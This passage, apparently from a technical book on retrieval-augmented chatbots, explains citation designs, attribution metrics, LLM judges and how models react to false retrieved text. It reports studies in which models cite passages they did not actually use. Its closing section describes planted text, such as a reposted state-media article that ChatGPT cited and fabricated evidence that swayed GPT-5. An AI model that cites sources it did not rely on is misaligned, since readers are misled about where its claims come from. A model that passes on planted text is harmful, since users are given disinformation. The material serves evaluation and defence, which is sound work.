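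## Writing an answer with sources

A system that has found the right text, in the right version, still has to show the user which source each claim comes from. Retrieval alone doesn't do this, because a model can use a passage without naming it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on ways to link a model's text to evidence. Most of the approaches follow one of three designs: the model names sources from memory, the model cites passages it received before writing, or software checks a finished answer against a search and revises it. Among the 126 approaches that use outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before writing and 18% search for it afterwards.

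### Citing from memory

In the simplest design, the model answers the question and then generates a title, an author or a link in the same way as the rest of the text. The model does not search for sources, so this design takes little compute and needs no document collection. However, it guarantees nothing about the source, including whether it exists.

After a model writes an answer, software can check whether the papers it cites exist. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) looks up each cited paper's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, in the Crossref database and compares the titles. If that fails, it searches for the title and compares the ten best results. A citation passes if the titles have a similarity of at least 0.9. The check ignores authors and years because those given by models often differ from the database.

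A citation could pass the test even if the cited paper never makes the claim. The test would also suit a regional system poorly. A court decision from Buenos Aires or an article in a Chilean newspaper usually has no DOI, so a genuine local source could fail.

### Citing the retrieved passages

The software numbers the retrieved passages and instructs the model to put the number of the supporting passage after each claim. When the model has finished, the software replaces the numbers with titles and links.

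Because the software holds the list, it can guarantee that every cited source exists, that the model received it and that the link is right. If the model cites passage 7 when it received only four, the software can reject the citation. But the number doesn't show whether passage 3 supports the sentence that cites it, or whether the model took the claim from that passage. Models sometimes add facts that appear in none of the passages or that contradict them. They may also cite an English passage when the better evidence is in another language.

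Fanar-Sadiq uses this design for questions about religious law. Abbas and colleagues instruct the model to separate the ruling from the evidence and to label each piece of evidence with the word CITE and a number. Software then matches the labels to the retrieved documents and records which ones the answer cited. It also removes duplicate references and puts the remaining details into one format. Otherwise, two passages from the same legal opinion could look like two independent sources. The team acknowledges that citations may still be incomplete.

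### Checking a finished answer

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) developed *RARR*, a research-then-revise method that works on text from any model. In one of their examples, a short draft about how the nose switches between nostrils states that the switch happens about every 45 minutes during sleep.

A language model first writes questions about every point in the draft, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?" It does this three times, and the system pools the questions to cover more of the text. For each question, the system fetches five web pages through Google Search, splits them into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant snippet.

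The model then compares the answer implied by the draft with the one implied by the snippet. In the example, an article gives an average of about two hours, so the model changes the draft's "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest alone. If it finds no disagreement, it changes nothing. Finally, the system attaches up to five snippets as a report on the evidence.

The edits have to be small because an editor could otherwise get perfect attribution by replacing the draft with a copy of a source. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the draft survives:

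preservation = max(1 − edits / length of the draft, 0)

The edits are the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old text into the new one. The nose draft has 170 characters and the correction takes seven edits, so it scores 1 − 7/170 = 0.96. The system rejects any correction that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the draft's length.

Small edits can leave part of an error behind. In the example, the corrected sentence takes its number from a respectable article but still begins "When you sleep". The article gives an average and doesn't mention sleep.

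The choice of snippets for the final report creates another weakness. The system picks the set with the highest value of this sum:

coverage = Σ (highest relevance of any snippet in the report to question *i*)

A snippet can be highly relevant to a question without supporting what the draft says. The method can guarantee that its snippets come from real pages, but not that they support every sentence in the draft. Gao and colleagues also point out that a claim with a source may still be false, because the source may be wrong.

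### Fanar's attribution service

Fanar 1.0 offered a service of this kind, and Abbas and colleagues trace its method to Gao's team. Given the user's question and Fanar's finished answer, the service searched a collection of factual documents, including Wikipedia articles and facts from Data Commons, a Google project that gathers public statistics. A language model then revised the answer as little as possible and added references. If a user asked for the length of the Nile, the service would compare Fanar's answer with Wikipedia and correct it if the two differed.

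The service was optional and separate from the model. The team didn't change the model because doing so might have affected how it answered in general, along with other work that depended on it, such as evaluation and safety guardrails. A separate service also lets developers replace the model or the collection without rebuilding the other. However, users must wait longer for the search and revision, and those who don't turn the service on get unchecked answers.

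The collection that such a service searches limits what it can correct. Gao and colleagues searched the web, while Fanar's service searched a fixed set of documents. Wikipedia is good for checking the length of the Nile, but it probably has nothing on a recent by-law in Doha.

Human testers disliked around 15% of Fanar 1.0's answers, mostly because of factual errors. The team presents retrieval and attribution as attempts to reduce these errors, but its description of the attribution service includes no test results, so it is unclear how many errors the service corrected or whether it introduced new ones.

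The attribution service may not have continued into Fanar 2.0. In a table comparing the two generations, Abbas and colleagues list the attribution component under Fanar 1.0, but they list only the component for recent events as retained. They give no reason in the table or in the chapters on the orchestrator and the lessons learned.

The Fanar 2.0 team trained the model to check facts in a new way. The model drafts an answer, generates and answers a related question, compares the two answers, and then either replies or abstains. This check uses only the model's memory, so it gives the user no source to read.

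### Citing during or after writing

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that cite while writing with systems that add or check citations afterwards. Nearly all used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On ALCE, a set of open questions, the most elaborate system that cited afterwards included 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On FEVER, a set of single claims to verify, citing while writing was more precise but included only 27% of the expected sources, compared with 74% for citing afterwards.

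Two librarians also rated samples of the output. They found every claim fully supported in 78% of the answers with later citations and 69% of the others, and at least one invented or unexpected source in 37% and 41% respectively. The last two figures overstate how often sources were invented, because they also include real sources outside the test's reference collection.

For high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend writing the answer first and adding citations afterwards. Their comparison doesn't fully support this advice, because the systems also differed in other ways and some of the rated systems had no retrieval. Retrieval made a larger difference than the timing of citations. On FEVER, it raised the citation score of systems that cite while writing from 27% to 77%. A team with a limited budget should therefore improve its search before adding a revision step.

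### One answer under two designs

Suppose a user asks about Amália, the Portuguese model, and the chatbot's answer has three sentences. The first is true and the other two are false. The table shows what could happen to each sentence.

| Sentence | Fact | Citing retrieved passages | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese universities and research centres built Amália. | True | Gets a news report that supports it | Gets a government page that supports it |
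| They trained it from scratch. | They extended EuroLLM-9B | Gets the same news report | Stays, above the same government page |
| Its training data end in June 2026. | They end in June 2024 | Gets the model card | Corrected to June 2024 |

In the system that cites retrieved passages, the search returns a news report about the launch and the top of the model card. Neither passage mentions EuroLLM-9B, so the model supplies that information from its training and cites the news report because that report is about the builders. The passage from the card includes the full name, AMALIA 9B 0626 SFT, but not the training cutoff. The model wrongly gives "0626" as the cutoff and cites the card.

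The software accepts both citations because they point to passages it supplied. It would flag an error only if the model left out a citation number or used one that didn't exist. Better retrieval could have prevented the mistake about the cutoff, since the model would probably have copied the right date from a passage that included it.

In the system that checks afterwards, one of the questions is "When do Amália's training data end?" The search finds June 2024 in the card, and the editor changes one digit. The method handles this kind of error best because the question is obvious and the evidence gives a different date.

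Whether it catches the other false sentence depends on the query. If the query is "Which model does Amália extend?", the search should find EuroLLM-9B. If it is "Who trained Amália?", the search finds a government page that names the universities. That matches the draft, so the false sentence stays and the page is listed below it as a source.

A builder can reduce this risk in both designs by comparing each sentence with the source it cites and removing any sentence the source does not support. But for most sentences, this comparison requires judging meaning, which a model can get wrong.

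### Why quotations are easier to check

Software that has the original can check an exact quotation without such judgment, by looking up the cited verse and comparing the two texts character by character. This doesn't work for a paraphrase, because an accurate one may share hardly any words with the source, and a false one may differ from it only by the word "not".

Fanar's developers use this property of quotations in two ways. While writing an answer, the model in Fanar-Sadiq can call a tool that returns the stored text of a verse. Once the answer is finished, a validator looks for Qur'anic text in it, finds the closest verse, checks the reference and inserts the canonical wording. The software also builds the link from the chapter and verse numbers, so it can't lead to a different verse from the one looked up.

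User logs showed that Fanar quoted verses spontaneously, although the team had excluded them from its training data. The team therefore trained Fanar 2.0 to put markers around verses so that software could find and check them.

The validator can correct a misquoted verse, but not an argument built on the misquotation. If the model invents a phrase in a verse and then explains what the phrase means, the explanation stays after the verse is restored. A builder who streams answers to the user as the model writes them, as Fanar-Sadiq can, should hold back each quotation until it has been checked.

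The check also has to cover the reference. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tests models with images that pair a genuine Qur'an quotation with the number of a different verse. A program that checked only the wording would accept these pairs. Looking up the cited verse and comparing its text with the quotation is safer, since some phrases occur in many verses. One refrain appears 31 times in chapter 55.

Even a genuine verse with the right number may not support the claim. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) describes an answer in which Fanar cited verse 2:282 as evidence that men's and women's testimony has equal weight. An automated checker found that the verse concerns testimony in financial matters and doesn't support the claim. The link led to a different verse, 65:2, which the checker marked as unrelated because it concerns divorce. Building the link from the verse number would have led readers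 to the cited verse, but that verse still wouldn't have supported the claim.

The checker's verdict on 65:2 is debatable, because that verse also calls for two just witnesses. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) gives a similar case. When asked which verse makes fasting obligatory, Fanar gave 2:185, but the reference answer was 2:183. Both verses command fasting, though 2:183 is more explicit, so comparing characters can't settle this case or the one about witnesses.

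Quotations from the Qur'an are unusually easy to check because it has a standard text and numbered verses. Hadith are harder, since different collections can report the same saying in different words, and Abbas and colleagues list better checking of hadith quotations as future work. National laws are more like the Qur'an in this respect, so a legal chatbot could have the model supply only the article number and let software insert the text in force on the relevant date.

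For other kinds of text, a builder can ask the model to add a short quotation from the source to each paraphrased claim. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the passage, and the user can compare them with the claim without reading the whole document.

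## Measuring whether the sources support the answer

Software can check exact quotations, but most sentences in an answer are paraphrases, so somebody has to judge whether the source supports them. Journalists did this by hand in the EBU study. A team that adjusts its search every week doesn't have time for that much reading, so it usually leaves most of the judging to another model. The team then needs to know what the model's score measures and how far to trust it.

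### Four separate questions

A cited claim raises four questions: whether it is true, whether the source supports it, whether the model used the source, and whether the source is reliable. The answers can differ, as these examples show. Three of the examples use the invented health minister Ana Rojas and her successor, Luis Vera.

| Claim | Cited source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Rojas is the health minister. | Ministry profile from before she left | False, though an official source supports it |
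| Luis Vera is the health minister. | Report on a hospital strike that mentions only Rojas, "the former minister" | True, but the source doesn't support it |
| Santiago is the capital of Chile. | Encyclopedia article on Chile | True and supported, but the model answered from memory and then found a matching page |
| Luis Vera is the health minister. | Anonymous forum post | True and supported, but the source is unreliable |

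Most research concentrates on whether the source supports the claim, because checking this takes only the claim and the source. Checking whether the claim is true takes a reference answer from somewhere else, and checking whether the source is reliable takes some knowledge of its publisher. To find out whether the model used the source, a tester has to change the source and run the system again.

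Even so, there is little agreement on how to measure it. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 metrics and 17 evaluation frameworks in their survey, but only two of the frameworks appeared in more than one study. They sort the metrics into seven dimensions, such as correctness and relevance, but none covers whether the model used the source it cites.

### Citation recall and precision

Hannah Rashkin and colleagues set out the usual standard for human raters in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if a reader would accept it after the words "According to this source". A false statement can pass this test if the source is wrong. For example, "According to the ministry's profile, Ana Rojas is the health minister" accurately reports an outdated profile that still names her.

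Tianyu Gao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind RARR) turned this idea into two scores for their 2023 benchmark, ALCE:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences

citation precision = citations that contribute to full support / all citations

For recall, the evaluator checks whether all the passages cited for a sentence, read together, fully support it. A sentence with no citation counts as unsupported. For precision, a citation scores zero if its sentence lacks full support or if the citation is superfluous, meaning that it doesn't support the sentence on its own and the other citations are enough without it. ALCE uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, to make these decisions.

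Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the health ministry in four sentences, with five citations:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis Vera is the health minister. | Reshuffle report, strike report | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Ana Rojas, whom Vera replaced in November, has criticised the handling of the hospital strike. | Reshuffle report, strike report | Yes | 2 of 2 |
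| Rojas had been minister since 2022. | Ministry profile, which gives no starting date | No | 0 of 1 |
| The strike ended on 4 December. | None | No | None to count |

Recall is 2/4 = 50%, and precision is 3/5 = 60%. The strike report is unnecessary in the first sentence because it doesn't name Vera. In the second sentence, each report supplies a part that the other lacks, so both count.

Deleting the last two sentences would raise recall to 100% and precision to 75% without adding any information to the answer. A very short answer copied from one passage can score 100% on both measures, so builders also need to measure whether the answer covers what the user asked.

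The score also depends on the exact scoring rules. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) scores answers that cite both text and images. It gives half marks for partial support and averages precision across sentences. Each citation in the second sentence above would earn half a mark, since neither report supports the whole sentence. If a sentence without citations counts as zero, precision would be (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%. The same answer scores 60% under one rule and 25% under another, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

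### What CiteEval changes

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that support alone is a poor measure of citation quality. A citation can get full marks even when the search returned a much better source. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, but a physics book would be more credible.

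The opposite problem arises when a passage supports only part of a sentence. The passage may get no credit, even if it is the best source available and would help a reader check that part.

They also object to scoring sentences that need no source, such as those that repeat the user's question, follow from earlier sentences in the answer or state that the documents don't contain the answer. In 1,200 answers, annotators traced 87.0% of the statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to the model's memory and 0.6% to the question.

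CiteEval gives the evaluator the question, the whole answer and every retrieved passage, including the uncited ones. For each statement, the evaluator first decides where it came from. If it came from the passages, the evaluator lists edits that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one, and rates the citations from 1 to 5. The evaluator doesn't rate statements that came from elsewhere.

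That last rule is questionable for a regional system because readers can't check uncited facts from the model's memory, which is unreliable on local subjects. A builder could adopt the rest of CiteEval but count uncited facts as failures.

CiteEval's automated version uses GPT-4o. Its ratings of individual statements correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for an older recall score that uses a smaller model. However, the human raters followed CiteEval's own guidelines, which favours its metric. Another recall score based on support reached 0.61 when it also used GPT-4o, so the stronger model probably explains much of the improvement. All the questions were in English.

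Xu and colleagues also show that models' scores and rankings depend on how missing citations are treated. Llama 3 70B came first among twelve models when uncited statements counted against a model, but GPT-4o came first when only cited statements counted. LongCite 9B, which was trained to cite but wrote long answers with many uncited statements, scored 0.56 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second.

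### Whether the model used the source

A model may generate an answer from its training and then cite a passage that contains the same words. A reader who only wants to check the claim can still use that passage. But if a ministry updates its page to name a new minister, the model may still output the old minister's name and cite the updated page.

The usual term for genuine use of a source is faithfulness. Many papers on RAG also use the word to mean that the source supports the answer, so a "faithfulness score" may not measure whether the model used the source.

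Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. This figure comes from a single model, Command R+, which Cohere designed for RAG.

They gave the model real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each, and noted which passages it cited for which phrases. These phrases were very short, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added a cited phrase to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The bare phrase states no fact, so they took a citation of the altered passage as a sign that the model was only matching words.

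When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 (12%) of the 936 cases where the new answer still contained the phrase. The figure was 55% for passages the model had originally cited for something else and 57% for passages it had considered relevant but not cited.

The 57% therefore measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in the condition where this happened most, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model might have cited some of those passages in a second run anyway, since they were relevant to the question. Wallat and colleagues also point out that adding text could change how the model arrives at its answer. The experiment shows that a model can cite a passage because of a few matching words, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use.

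A builder can run a more direct test by changing a fact in the cited passage, such as replacing Vera's name in the reshuffle report with another name. If the answer still names Vera and cites the altered report, the model did not take the name from that report. The test works best on facts the model could have learned in training, because it can't answer from memory about newer ones.

### LLM judges in other languages

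Benjamin Muller and colleagues published the first study of attribution across languages in 2023. They had people judge, in five languages, whether retrieved passages supported the answers of a system that could use passages in a different language from the question. Even among answers that exactly matched the reference, up to half had no support in any retrieved passage, which checking only for correct answers would have missed.

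Later studies tested whether a language model could make these judgments instead. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) used 250 questions in each of English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Native speakers wrote the questions, to avoid the unnatural wording of translated tests. Five models answered them from Wikipedia passages, and native speakers judged whether the passages supported each of the 2,322 sentences in the answers.

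The human judges needed careful instructions too. In early trials, their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then added a label for hard cases and a flow chart for each decision. In the final data, agreement ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across languages. The English set took about 25 hours, or 5.5 minutes per question.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues then compared four LLM judges with the human labels. They used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing scores 50%. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 59.7% and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 66.7%. When the prompt included the human judges' guidelines, the scores rose to 71.6% and 72.6%. Adding the guidelines takes little effort, so it is worth doing in any language.

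Those models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. The benchmark leaves out Arabic, Portuguese and questions whose answers change over time. A judge that does well on it could still accept a page about last year's minister as support for a claim about the current one.

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, tested newer LLM judges on Romanian government documents. For each of 100 questions, Gemini wrote one answer with access to the document and one without. Two native speakers chose the answer that stayed closer to the document. The judges did best when they split each answer into statements and checked them one by one. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human choice, with results from an English test for comparison.

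| Judge | Romanian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 94% |

The oldest of the three models was the best judge in Romanian, so a newer model won't necessarily judge better. But choosing between two answers is easier than deciding whether a source supports a single claim. Creanga and Dinu also warn that Gemini may favour its own writing style, since it wrote the answers it judged.

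*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) checks the LLM judge for IslamicFaithQA, one of the benchmarks later used for Fanar-Sadiq, against human annotators. On 200 answers, half in Arabic and half in English, the judge agreed with the annotators 79% of the time. The annotators didn't agree very well with each other either (kappa 0.51). The task was to mark answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the result doesn't show how well the judge can tell whether a source supports an answer.

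Some researchers never check how well their LLM judge works. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual research. Eight did not evaluate the judge directly, and three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages. Others checked the judge only where it was easiest. For example, one team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

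The review also cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, especially in languages with few resources or a non-Latin script. A judge model that scores answers too highly in the local language can make a weak system look good.

### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

If a builder knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the score. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

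true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and accepts 80% of a system's claims. The true share of supported claims is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%.

For example, if the sources support 727 of 1,000 claims, the judge accepts 95% of those, or 691. It also wrongly accepts 40% of the other 273, or 109, so it accepts 800 claims in total.

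With these error rates, the raw score is too high when the true share is below 89% and too low when it is above. These errors also make differences between systems look smaller. A real improvement of 10 points raises the raw score by only 5.5 points, because 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55.

The agreement rate alone is not enough to make this correction. Suppose the true share is 60%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55 matches human judgments 79% of the time and gives a score of 75%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.925 also matches them 79% of the time, but gives a score of 45%. If a paper gives only the agreement rate, readers can't tell which of these two judges is closer to the one it used.

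To estimate the two rates, a builder needs some claims labelled by both people and the judge. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the rates above came from 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and the 80% came from 1,000 further claims, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 64% to 82%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from about 77.5% to 82.5%, which excludes the best estimate of 73%.

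*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak judge makes the correction unstable. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.40, the formula's denominator is only 0.20, so a one-point error in the raw score moves the corrected score by five points. It would be better to find another judge or rely on human evaluators.

Reusing the same labelled claims for several systems also requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on each system's output. This may not hold if one system shares the judge's base model and others don't. The share of supported claims can differ between the labelled set and the test set, but both should cover the same language and subject, because error rates measured on English news are a poor guide to error rates on Arabic legal opinions.

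### Finding the step that failed

A low score for the whole system doesn't show what to fix. The system may have routed the question incorrectly, the search may have missed the right passage, or the model may have misread it. Each step therefore needs its own test, which involves giving it the correct output from the previous step.

Suppose routing succeeds 90% of the time, retrieval 80% and use of the passage 90%. If the errors are independent, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so about 65% of questions pass all three steps. The last column shows what would happen if the builder made one step perfect and left the others unchanged.

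| Step | How to test it alone | Success rate | Questions that would pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Compare the chosen route with one assigned by a person | 90% | 72% |
| Retrieval | Send questions by the right route and look for the known passage | 80% | 81% |
| Use of the passage | Give the model the right passage by hand | 90% | 72% |

Retrieval is the best place to start in this case, and the builder can then check which part of it failed. If the right passage is among the twenty candidates but not among the four that the model receives, the reranker ranked it too low. If it isn't among the candidates, either the first search missed it or the collection doesn't contain it.

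Errors are often not independent. A question in heavy dialect, for example, may confuse both the router and the retriever. When failures overlap like this, more questions pass every step. With the rates above, the share that passes every step could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. A builder can avoid assuming independence by measuring retrieval only on questions the system routed correctly, and passage use only on those where its search also succeeded. Multiplying these two rates by the routing rate gives the exact share that passes every step.

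The share of correct answers can still be higher than the product of the three rates, because a model can sometimes answer correctly without the passage. That may be one reason why the system Amiraz and colleagues tested on Emirati laws did slightly better than that product. Counting such answers as successes would hide a search problem that reappears when users ask about something newer.

### How much 200 questions can show

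Regional teams often have to write their own test questions, and 200 in one dialect is already a lot of work. Suppose a system answers 150 of them correctly. A simple and fairly reliable interval adds two successes and two failures before the calculation:

*p* = (150 + 2) / (200 + 4) = 0.745

95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / 204) = 0.745 ± 0.060

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 68.5% to 80.5%. Cutting the margin from 6 points to 3 would take about 800 questions. A test of 1,000 questions spread equally over five dialects gives a margin of less than 3 points for the overall rate, but still about 6 for each dialect.

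A team should run the old and new versions of a system on the same questions and look at those where the results differ. If the new version gets 160 right instead of 150, it may have corrected 20 wrong answers and got 10 others wrong that the old version had right. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally good, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

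The interval assumes that the results are independent. Sentences from the same answer are not, because one bad passage can cause errors in several of them, so 200 answers of five sentences each provide less information than 1,000 separate claims. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If three colleagues from Cairo wrote all the questions, adding more of their questions would not show how well the system serves users in Upper Egypt.

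If an LLM judge marks the answers, its errors add further uncertainty. For a test of only 200 short answers, having people mark them all may be simpler. At the pace of the MEMERAG annotators, that would take about 18 hours.

### Why user ratings are weak evidence

User ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from real questions. Abbas and colleagues report that users liked 77.4% of the 6,441 Fanar-Sadiq answers they rated, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

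The larger problem is that the people who chose to rate answers may not represent all users. The system had about 1.9 million uses in less than a year, and only about one in 300 received a rating. Some uses came through its programming interface, where people may have had no rating button. The true share of satisfied users would be about 87% if dissatisfied users were twice as likely to rate an answer as satisfied ones, and about 63% if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate. The published figures don't show which estimate is closer.

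A like also doesn't mean that the answer was right. People usually ask because they don't know the answer, and few will open the cited source before rating the response. They may like a fluent answer with a wrong citation, or dislike a correct ruling because they hoped for a different one.

Ratings are more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. A sudden rise in dislikes after an update is a good reason to look at the logs. A reviewer who reads 50 disliked answers with their sources will probably find more faults than one who reads 50 chosen at random, but only the random sample can give an error rate for the whole service.

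## When the retrieved text is wrong

A source can fully support an answer and still be wrong. Often the page is out of date, but a page can also be wrong when it is first published.

### Errors, contradictions, bad translations and planted text

| Kind of text | Example | What might reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A newspaper misprints a hospital's opening year | Other reports give a different year |
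| Contradictory passages | Two newspapers give different death tolls for one flood | Comparing the two passages |
| Poor machine translation | A page about tuition fees becomes a page about bribes | Odd wording, or the original page |
| Planted text | A site posing as a news outlet publishes an invented scandal | Often nothing in the text itself |

A citation makes an error in the retrieved text more persuasive, because readers tend to trust a named source and few of them open it. They are more likely to believe a misprint if it comes from a reputable newspaper. If two passages disagree and the answer links to only one, readers don't see the other. They can also mistake a badly translated page in their own language for local knowledge.

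Planted text gains credibility from the genuine sources listed beside it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research organisation ISD, describes an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. ChatGPT cited it alongside verified sources when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German about Ukrainian war crimes.

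Fabricated evidence can also influence the model. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports a case study in which such evidence made GPT-5 rate a false claim as more believable and change its advice.

### Trusting memory or the passage

Suppose a model can answer 60% of a set of questions correctly from memory, and the retrieved passages are right for 80%. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent, the chance that the passage is right depends on the source's accuracy *s* and the model's accuracy *m*:

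P(passage right) = *s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *s*)]

The probability that the passage is right is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73 here, so the model should follow the passage. If the source is right only half the time, the probability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40, so the model should keep its own answer.

Telling the model to trust the passages therefore works with the better source but fails with the weaker one. Over 1,000 questions with the weaker source, a model that always follows the passages gets 500 right, compared with 600 from memory alone. Telling it to trust its memory instead would reduce the number of correct answers with the better source from 800 to 600.

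When a retrieved passage and the model disagree, the passage is more likely to be right if its source is more accurate than the model, and the model's accuracy varies by subject. Latam-GPT answers about 40% of the CHOCLO questions about Latin America correctly. If a model with that accuracy disagreed with a source that is right half the time, the source would be right in 60% of the cases where one of them was. On the capitals of countries, a model might be right 99% of the time, and a source that is right 80% of the time would be right in only 4% of such cases.

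The calculation fails if the errors are not independent. If the model learned a false claim in training from the same page that the search later returns, its memory matches the passage, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

### What models do with a false passage

Researchers call a clash between a passage and the model's memory a context-memory conflict, and a clash between two passages an inter-context conflict (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026). RGB, an early benchmark, included 200 questions with false passages about things the model already knew. Its prompt instructed the model to point out factual errors in the documents and give the correct answer (*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2023).

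In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models give up a right answer for a wrong one in a document, and how often they keep a wrong answer when the document has the right one. They asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one in which the researchers had altered the answer. The table shows what three of the models did when only one of the two answers, the model's own or the document's, was right. In the remaining cases, the models gave some other answer.

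| Model | Kept right answer despite false passage | Adopted false passage | Adopted true passage over wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Models rejected wrong values more often when they were implausible. For the maximum daily dose of one drug, GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted a passage with the dose altered to 45 mg but not one with the dose altered to 300 mg.

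This kind of judgment can beat either fixed rule. In the example with the weaker source, there are 500 questions on which the model's memory and the passage disagree and one of them is right. At the rates measured for it in ClashEval, Claude Opus would answer about 356 of these correctly, compared with 200 if it always followed the passage and 300 if it always kept its own answer.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same difficulty. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, tested six models in ten languages, including Bengali, Icelandic and Swahili. On 898 questions about named people, places and things, the models kept a correct answer only 13.4% of the time after reading a false passage in the same language. When their own answer was wrong and the passage was right, they switched to the correct answer 81.0% of the time. The average rate of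 keeping a correct answer varied little by language, from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese.

The researchers told the models to answer from the passage and switched off step-by-step reasoning, so the 13.4% figure partly measures how well the models followed that instruction. The figure is still relevant because most RAG systems use the same instruction.

Models most often resist retrieved passages about facts that change over time, where retrieval is most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time predicted resistance more strongly and consistently than how well known the fact was. A system can therefore accept a wrong passage about a drug dose but resist a correct one that names a new minister.

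### Why more searching doesn't solve it

A model that can search again could look for other evidence, but one false document often stops it from doing so. *DRNOISE* (2026) consists of 100 tasks, such as finding the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer, though no single record states it. A second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking document that directly gives a wrong answer.

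| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every task, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. When the researchers supplied all the records directly, together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. It could usually find the correct answer when it had all the evidence, but it tended to stop searching once it had a ready-made answer.

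The test is deliberately hard because the false answer is stated outright and the model must work out the true one. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 in the run they used for comparison. Many questions to a regional chatbot are closer to this easier version.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found a similar effect in a collection of 15,476 invented web articles. When they placed one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Several articles supported each true claim, while usually no other article supported the false one. The models still rarely searched further, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

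None of these experiments included Fanar, Latam-GPT or Amália. The most closely related model tested was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller version of Latam-GPT's base model. In the ten-language test, it kept a correct answer about 17% of the time, slightly more often than average.

### When two languages give different answers

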